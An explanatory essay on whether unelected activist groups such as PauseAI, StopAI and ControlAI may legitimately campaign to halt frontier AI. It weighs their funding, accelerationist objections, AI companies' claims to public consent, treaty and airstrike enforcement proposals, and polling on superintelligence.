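# Is it legitimate for an unelected minority to campaign to halt AI for humanity?

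## Who campaigns to halt AI, who pays for it, and the charge of elite rule

A few small advocacy groups, including PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI, want governments to stop companies from building the most advanced AI. Their opponents object that a handful of unelected activists, funded by a few rich donors, are trying to overrule everybody else. The campaigners make much the same complaint about the AI companies, whose executives are also unelected.

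Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, which a few companies build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all people at nearly all of them. A halt is any enforced stop to frontier AI development, and a pause is a halt that ends once stated conditions hold. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, whether or not the decision is correct. For example, an engineer who correctly warns that a bridge is about to fall can still have no right to close it, while the town council has that right even if it uses it badly. So proving that superintelligence is dangerous wouldn't settle who may forbid it, and the activists could be few and still be right.

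People use the word "campaign" for four different acts. Persuading the public and lobbying lawmakers bind nobody, though a lobbyist with money may get a hearing that others don't. Breaking the law, say by blocking an office door, imposes something on particular people without their agreement. Enforcing a halt binds everyone, including people who would have gained from the technology, but no activist group has the power to do that, so activists can only ask somebody who does.

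The strength of the charge of minority rule depends partly on whom campaigners ask for a halt. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes, an international treaty, like those that banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs, and a "unilateral supply-chain pause". Virtually all the chips for training AI depend on Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses, so if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would stop. PauseAI proposes to lobby the companies and the governments with leverage over them. A treaty would at least have the agreement of the governments that signed it, whereas a halt through ASML would bind the world by the decision of one Dutch company, or of a government that pressured it. The charge of minority rule would have real force against such a halt, which would also be hard to reconcile with PauseAI's own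 demand for a global halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control".

### The groups

PauseAI began in 2023, when its founder, Joep Meindertsma, opened a server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation behind it to February 2024. The fullest account of its size comes from its own fundraising. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, count more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred volunteer applicants a month. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew 300 marchers. Da Rui and Fournes put the organisation's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, with enough money left to last until October 2026. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, records donations of €715,000 to the Dutch foundation through December 2025; the figures may differ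 because one counts money spent and the other money received. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders, had revenue of $288,319 in 2024. PauseAI UK, in an appeal for core funding, said it had about three months of money left.

StopAI prefers sit-ins to petitions. One of its members, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, was sentenced to two weeks in jail for helping to block the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

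The Future of Life Institute is older and works mostly through open letters and lobbying. In March 2023 it called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Elon Musk as an early funder and describes a "large and unconditional" gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The institute raised little in 2025, and its accounts show it drawing on its endowment. It does not always ask for a halt. In September 2026 it signed a letter to the US Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that asked for binding safety standards and independent audits. This was ordinary consumer-protection lobbying, and the other signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports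 and Public Citizen, which have done such work for decades.

ControlAI concentrates on briefing lawmakers.

### The funding charge

The first detailed version of the charge, about influence inside government, came from Politico in 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and whose donors fund much AI safety work. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022, with nearly $3 million for the first group. The Senate majority leader's three chief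 lieutenants on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office, working on AI or biosecurity.

Other money went to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of another donor network. He said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the plan was not yet final.

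Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme neither screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risks nor steers them to particular offices, and pointed to other nonprofits that pay for congressional fellows. A 1970 statute allows the practice. Still, in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it required no particular worldview. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where such fellows come from. That seems fair, because elected officials can't weigh advice properly if they don't know who is paying for it.

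The advisers mostly recommended licensing, not a halt. The critics whom Politico quoted feared that licences would shut out competitors and so protect OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with financial and personal links to Moskovitz and his foundation. The donors were thus accused of being too kind to the AI industry in 2023 and of trying to strangle it two years later.

The later version rests largely on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher. *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt's article for the technology site Techdirt, used public grant records to estimate that effective altruist funders had put half a billion dollars since 2014 into work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The count left out money for work on bias, privacy, disinformation and jobs. By November 2025 the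 estimate had passed $1 billion, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's claim that this money had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI.

The billion dollars covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk by hundreds of entities, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that PauseAI wants to stop. PauseAI's stated budget since 2023 and PauseAI US's 2024 revenue total less than $900,000, under 0.1% of a billion dollars. That sum omits the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, so the share for all groups that seek a halt must be larger, but most of the money clearly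 didn't go to them.

PauseAI US (2024) told supporters that it had received nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large AI safety funder, although it had received smaller grants from the fund before. Greg Colbourn, a donor to PauseAI US, complained on its fundraising page that the big funders were still "overwhelmingly focused" on technical safety research when, in his view, only a global moratorium would save anyone. *Funders*, from the AI data research group Epoch AI, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026, which is about 38 times what PauseAI says it has spent in total.

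Open Philanthropy answered Sacks that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and that it also expects great benefits from the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg two further replies. He said that the agreement of some wealthy people that AI is a serious risk is no argument against its being one. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, which was about legitimacy rather than correctness. His second reply is stronger. He said that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires paid to publicize. If a donor's propaganda had produced the public's distrust, one would expect the public to repeat the donor's message.

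The accusation grew in 2026. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a New York Post story on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more in pledges. The blogger called the story deceptive. Even on the report's own figures, only about $611 million of that went to candidates, political groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. By September, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described attacks on effective altruism as a theme of the Trump administration, which critics regarded as a distraction from the public's own concern. When protesters marched on OpenAI and Anthropic that month, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*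 (Eastman, 2026) described them as a "small but vocal contingent". That description is hard to reconcile with the claim that billions of dollars created the contingent.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank, makes the charge more carefully, arguing that the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically" and that the philosophy behind it reflects no consensus in society. Both claims may well be true, but they are also true of most causes in their early years. They support a demand that campaigners be open about their funding, but not a ban on calling for a halt.

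AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying for 2024, about three times PauseAI's budget for three years. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterms, much of it from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who favour regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, had also started an AI super PAC. This spending doesn't make the safety donors' influence any more democratic, but if large private donations disqualify a side from the argument, they disqualify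 both sides.

### The TESCREAL critique

A different objection treats the AI companies and the people who warn against them as one elite. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of linked ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. These include transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives the far future great weight in today's decisions. On this view, the race to build AGI and the fear of it grew up in the same circles, with money from the same donors and a shared belief that AGI will decide the fate of humanity. Building AGI safely and stopping it are then, the objection goes, two answers from the same people to their own question, which the public never chose as the main one about AI.

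Major AI safety funders have personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest safety donors, were early investors in the company. When Politico looked into the network in 2023, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and warns that its IPO will send billions of dollars into the effective altruism movement.

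Others stress that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to bad evidence by calling for more research, whereas AI companies fill the debate with talk of future dangers. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI's existential risks. AlgorithmWatch's position paper on longtermism adds that a focus on extinction looks neutral, because hardly anyone favours extinction, and so lets powerful people avoid "legitimate democratic questions" about present harms and trade-offs.

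A sales motive explains why a company would call its product awesomely powerful, but not why campaigners would ask for the product to be made illegal. A halt would also hurt the companies in which Moskovitz and Tallinn invested. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, dismisses the companies' published risk ratings as "marketing", which is close to Kayser-Bril's view of them. Kaufmyn, a member of StopAI, went further and made roughly the TESCREAL critique, telling Democracy Now! from jail that technology executives race ahead because they expect to be "uploaded and made immortal".

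The members also don't all share the ideology. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks and grievances, but said the group works to keep its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. So the critique is partly right, though about a smaller matter than Torres has in mind. PauseAI's leaders approve its messaging and can withdraw the brand licence from any chapter, which lets them decide what its supporters seem to be asking for. Political parties do this too, but unlike PauseAI they then stand for election.

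### ControlAI and the elected route

ControlAI's work is something of a test of the charge of elite rule, because it goes through elected politicians. Its staff explain the risks of superintelligence to legislators and their aides, and it urges citizens to write to their representatives. Leahy has testified to Congress and says that most people there had not heard of the issue. In Britain, he proposed a global "kill switch" for AI to the House of Lords in 2023. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

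A legislator's signature is a weak form of public consent. It comes from a representative of the people affected, but it takes little effort and changes no law, and voters may never hear of it. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. They use the story to show why a mass movement is necessary. It also shows that the decision still depended on voters, since a politician who agreed with the activists wanted public support before acting.

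Leahy's central demand is that governments "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", as they forbid private companies to build nuclear bombs. This would leave today's systems alone, but a law that worked would have to forbid some step on the way to superintelligence, such as training above a certain scale or letting AI systems design their successors. It would then begin to look like a halt to frontier AI. An earlier step would have to be forbidden because superintelligence depends on what a system can do, which nobody may know until the system exists, whereas an inspector can recognise a bomb programme by its uranium. A legislature would have to choose where to draw the line and defend that choice.

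The US Congress has started to consider such choices but has not yet made any. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the start of December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which is roughly the policy that alarmed Open Philanthropy's critics in 2023.

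The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what the campaigners want. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, strictly enough to effectively forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, though most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. One Republican backs it. But it is not the treaty-based pause that PauseAI asks for, and officials who answer to Congress and the president would set its limits.

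Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop the construction of data centres for what they call a "reasonable pause". Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* reports similar proposals in at least twelve states. Although the magazine is socialist, it opposes them. It argues that a moratorium would probably deepen the concentration of wealth that its supporters hope to prevent, and that the harder job is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first state moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

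## Arguments about who may decide

Maine's elected officials decided on the data centre moratorium, and its supporters could only ask for it. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions, object to what the campaigners ask for because they think society has already chosen AI and a halt would overrule that choice.

### The accelerationist argument

The argument seldom appears whole, but its parts fit together like this:

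1. People choose AI by using it.
2. Elected governments have allowed companies to build it.
3. A halt would take away that choice, along with AI's benefits.
4. Nobody elected the people who campaign for a halt.
5. So they have no right to bring one about.

One argument against such campaigns comes mostly from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He writes that in a free market, buyers and sellers make a deal only if both gain. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he adds that companies that create a technology keep only about 2% of its value, and everyone else gets the rest. On this view, anyone who slows AI takes something from the public. Where AI would have prevented deaths, Andreessen calls the delay "a form of murder". He applied the words "unelected, and unaccountable" to credentialed experts in general, but they fit the pause groups reasonably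 well.

Reason Foundation's *Calls to regulate AI ignore how consumers help shape innovation* argues more carefully that the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter would put a small group of experts in charge and interrupt learning from users. Users find purposes and faults that designers miss. Music companies, for example, expected listeners to want files on their own hard drives, but streaming took over. Users' reports of chatbots' false statements also gave programmers a fuller picture of the problem than they could have got alone.

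OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore. But Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, argued in 2024 that use isn't consent. Consent normally means informed consent, and many users know little about AI's drawbacks, such as its demand for energy. People also adopt technologies they dislike because they fear falling behind at work. And someone who enjoys having a chatbot correct their grammar hasn't agreed to the construction of AGI. This last objection is the strongest, because it holds even for well-informed, enthusiastic users.

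Opting out is also harder than the market argument implies. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* points out that people can switch off location tracking on social media but not in a ride-hailing app. Andreessen's defence of markets also covers only the buyer and the seller, but if superintelligence might kill everyone, people who never bought a subscription bear the risk too. Reason Foundation's argument works well for faults that users can notice and companies can then fix, but badly for a fault that nobody survives. A halt to frontier AI could also leave today's chatbots on sale and remove only the choice of later, more capable ones.

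The claim about governments is partly true. In September 2026 President Trump, who was elected, rejected calls for AI regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But a government can later forbid what it now permits, so if companies' right to build superintelligence comes from government permission, a ban would remove that right. An accelerationist who relies on this premise can call a ban by Congress foolish but cannot call it illegitimate.

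Neither the campaigners nor Andreessen was elected, but that matters little because asking for a law is different from making one. The objection that the campaigners are unelected would hold if they could get a halt without going through anyone whom voters can remove. It would apply fully to a halt they won from a regulator or a chip company against the wishes of most people. It would apply to some degree even to a law that a legislature passed against majority opinion, though voters could punish the legislators at the next election.

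### The companies' claims to consent

PauseAI wants a halt to last until AI development is both safe and under democratic control. The demand for democratic control is about legitimacy, so PauseAI could still object if a company built a perfectly safe superintelligence without asking anyone. This demand rests on the argument that companies already decide for everyone. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) writes, "No one voted for this". Lovely thinks a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all.

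PauseAI admits that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow AI development because of the economic and strategic benefits. Democratic control could therefore lead to a decision to continue. PauseAI could still campaign against that decision, but it couldn't call the decision undemocratic.

The companies offer their own evidence of public consent, meaning that the people affected have agreed through a vote, their representatives or another recognised procedure. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but a benevolent king could promise the same without his subjects' consent. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of letting much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes this remark but says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ever asked the public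 whether it wanted their chatbots.

AI companies have consulted the public on other questions. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, this model's answers were less biased than the standard model's. In January 2026, however, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Meta has held online forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each.

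These experiments did consult the public, but only about details. Lovely complains that companies ask people how they would adjust the machine. The companies then decide for themselves whether to use the answers. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* sets a more modest standard than a vote, requiring that the public can challenge decisions and that the system responds. The companies' schemes don't meet that standard either. Wide access to chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because *Democratising AI* is right that access to AI is different from control over it.

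Samuel also answers the objection that the public is too ignorant to direct inventors. Voters needn't settle the technical details of AI policy, but they can say whether certain kinds of AI should exist. Samuel answers the claim that progress is unstoppable by citing human cloning, the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of space, and the moratorium that geneticists organised around the Asilomar conference of 1975. Asilomar is an awkward precedent for both sides because it shows that a halt can work, but the scientists who called it were an unelected minority, although they mainly stopped their own experiments.

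### When the companies slow down

Companies can also slow AI without asking the public. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident prompted the decision. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

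Anthropic didn't need anyone's vote to delay its new model, because the delay bound only Anthropic. Its customers must wait longer, but they had no right to a new model by January.

An agreement among rivals is harder to defend. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less.

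The plaintiffs object to companies restraining themselves collectively, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds as frightened of AI as any activist. He said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety.

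Three executives publicly agreed with a rival's essay, but that doesn't clearly amount to a deal with him, and Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks questioned why the companies needed Washington's approval to slow down. A company doesn't need approval to slow down alone, but competitors who want to slow down together may. The subscribers' complaint against the companies is much like the accelerationists' complaint against PauseAI, that a few unelected people are holding AI back for everyone. It fits the companies better because they could actually hold AI back.

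### Affected people, guardians and experts

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Superintelligence could affect everyone on Earth, so people in countries without an AI company have a claim to be heard. But a halt would affect everyone too, including a patient whose cancer a future system might have cured. The principle therefore counts against a decision made by Anthropic's board alone, by PauseAI's leaders alone, or even by the US Congress alone, which represents about 4% of humanity. It doesn't specify a procedure for deciding, and giving every affected person a veto would let any one of them block any decision.

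Landemore proposes a process that would lead to a global citizens' assembly. AI companies would first consult hundreds of millions of people through their chatbots, and online deliberation and national assemblies would follow. She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. Companies whose own conduct is in dispute would also run that stage, and their models are not neutral summarisers. An investigation by The Economist, which Landemore cites, compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

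*Democracy and its critics*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (1989), devotes two chapters to guardianship, or rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue. Dahl had earlier examined the idea in a book about who should control nuclear weapons. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, lists three of Dahl's arguments against guardianship: that ordinary people are no less competent in moral questions than an elite, that an elite that did know better wouldn't act on its knowledge unless the people controlled it, and that only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. Even if that is true, somebody would still have to choose those people, and AI companies and activists would choose very different ones.

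Anthropic comes close to guardianship when Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The sentiment is admirable, but it leaves a judgement about human survival to executives whom the public can't dismiss. Amodei also asks for laws that would give part of that judgement to others. PauseAI faces the same problem over how a halt would end. Experts would have to certify that development had become safe, and if no elected body could overrule or replace them, they would be guardians too.

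In a 2006 debate at Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy. His *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to coerce the rest. His opponent in the debate, the economist Bryan Caplan, thought "because I know best" a better claim than "because there are more of us" (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*). Estlund answers that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to it is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to everyone. Neither side in the AI dispute has experts whom reasonable people on the other side accept. So the worries of the researchers PauseAI cites are evidence of danger, and Amodei's skill at building AI is evidence that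 he understands it, but neither gives anyone a right to rule.

### Irreversible risk and the cost of delay

Campaigners can reply that a company that risks everyone's life imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it, while a halt only withholds a benefit that nobody yet has. Most people think it worse to poison a stranger than to fail to send him medicine. But a halt also forbids other people to make the medicine and the sick to buy it, which is more like blocking the road to the pharmacy. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

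Irreversibility is a better reason to treat the two differently, because voters could repeal a halt they regretted but nobody could undo an extinction. Still, repeal would not bring back the people who died during the halt, and it might come too late if an authoritarian state had built superintelligence in the meantime.

The value of delaying AI depends on disputed estimates. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). People who put the risk of extinction at 10% will easily believe that a year of safety research could lower it that much, but people who think the danger is imaginary won't.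 Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, but it still wouldn't settle whose estimate should bind everyone else.

Accelerationists also fear that a pause would never end. People would blame officials for any disaster that followed if they lifted a ban, but few would blame them for cures that went undiscovered while it stayed in place. A legislature could reduce this danger by making the halt expire after, say, two years unless legislators renewed it. That would also give voters a regular chance to change their minds.

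### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. When each of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for the rest, even if they all mean well. If a new kind of AI is too dangerous to build, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%.

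Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes aren't independent. If they were always wrong together, the chance of a mistake would be only 10%. Competition raises that chance, because a developer who expects a rival to go ahead has less reason to wait.

The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose the new AI is safe and useful, but any one of five parties can block it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41%. A halt through the chip-machine maker ASML would work this way.

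Majority rule does better in both cases. If a decision needed the support of at least three of the five, a wrong one would require at least three mistakes. Exactly three mistakes can happen in ten ways, each with probability 0.1^3 × 0.9^2, for a total of 0.81%. Four or five mistakes add about 0.05%. So the chance of error falls from 41% to under 1%, whether the error is to build or to block. Even someone who cares only about getting the answer right therefore has a reason to favour deciding together, though this argument too weakens if everyone makes the same mistakes.

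Countries have no common majority to appeal to, but Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, think they could still slow down together. They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which every hunter prefers to catch the stag with the others but will chase a hare if he doubts that they will stay. Countries and companies in this position need assurance more than force, so each must be able to check that the others have slowed down. Evaluators engaged by the companies can't give a rival government that assurance, so Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

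### Yudkowsky's enforced halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't trust assurance alone. In a March 2023 essay for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

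Researchers at the institute turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit the computing power used for training, track chips and ban research that led towards superintelligence. The researchers concede in the draft that this carries some risk of authoritarian abuse. That risk seems serious, because inspectors who can tell scientists what not to study could easily use that power for other purposes.

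Critics are right that a legally enforced halt would be coercive. The usual reply is that all law coerces, including the laws that keep private citizens from owning plutonium. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, but he thinks bosses can be legitimate. A law's legitimacy then depends on whether the people under it had a part in making it. Americans could vote out a Congress that ratified a treaty to halt AI, but Chinese citizens couldn't vote out their government, so its signature would be weaker evidence of their consent.

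A country that never signed the treaty is a harder case. Foreign aircraft might bomb its data centres to enforce a rule that its citizens had no part in making, directly or through a government. Yudkowsky's defenders can appeal to self-defence, since nobody needs an attacker's permission to stop an attack. But self-defence normally requires a threat that outsiders can recognise, and governments disagree about whether this one exists. The states that bombed would be judging their own case, and a state that bombed alone on a mistaken estimate of the threat would be a unilateralist in Bostrom's sense. The UN Security Council could supply some of the missing consent, because nearly every country accepted its authority by joining the UN, but the United States and China, the two leaders in frontier AI, could each veto its approval.

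## What opinion polls show about slowing AI

Governments have signed no treaty to halt AI, so campaigners have to rely mostly on opinion polls to show that the public supports them. The Future of Life Institute tried to show this support on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in".

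*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, lists the Statement's best-known signatories. They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. These people come from different professions and political camps, but they are as unelected as PauseAI, and petitions count only those who agree. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 gathered by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 for the same Statement. Even the larger number is under 0.002% of humanity.

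### What would count as buy-in

Scientific consensus would show that superintelligence is safe, and public buy-in would make it legitimate to build. The institute didn't specify whose buy-in it meant, how large a majority it required, or how to measure it. These choices could decide the outcome. If 55% of Americans came to favour building superintelligence while most people elsewhere opposed it, a US referendum decided by simple majority would lift the prohibition, but a world vote or a US referendum requiring two-thirds would keep it.

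The signatories also ask for strong public buy-in to lift the prohibition, but not to impose it. The prohibition would therefore stay in place if the public were evenly split or indifferent. Irreversibility may justify that default, but people who fear delay more than AI won't agree.

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, collected the early objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He thought any workable version would need a global body with dangerous powers, and he didn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to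 implement. Tegmark is right that a moral demand can come before a statute, but public agreement is part of this demand, and if nobody defines it, whoever administers the prohibition can decide when the public has agreed.

One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to stop AI more or less forever. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says in the press release that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. His reply addresses the safety condition, but under the Statement, a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would still be forbidden until the public wanted it.

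### The institute's own survey

The institute released a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), alongside the Statement. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a panel, and weighted the sample to match the population. The stated margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description was fairly balanced, mentioning both the enormous benefits proponents expect and the extreme risks critics fear.

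The firm then sorted people by how they thought superhuman AI should be developed:

- 30% said that it should never be developed.
- 34% said that developers should go ahead only once somebody has confirmed that it is safe and controllable.
- 16% were "ambiguous".
- 16% were "bought in", which means that they chose development through normal business processes or development as quickly as possible.

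The remaining respondents, about 4%, fell into none of these groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the 30% and the 34% separately, while the institute's headline figure of 64% combines them. The article discloses that its publisher receives funding from the institute.

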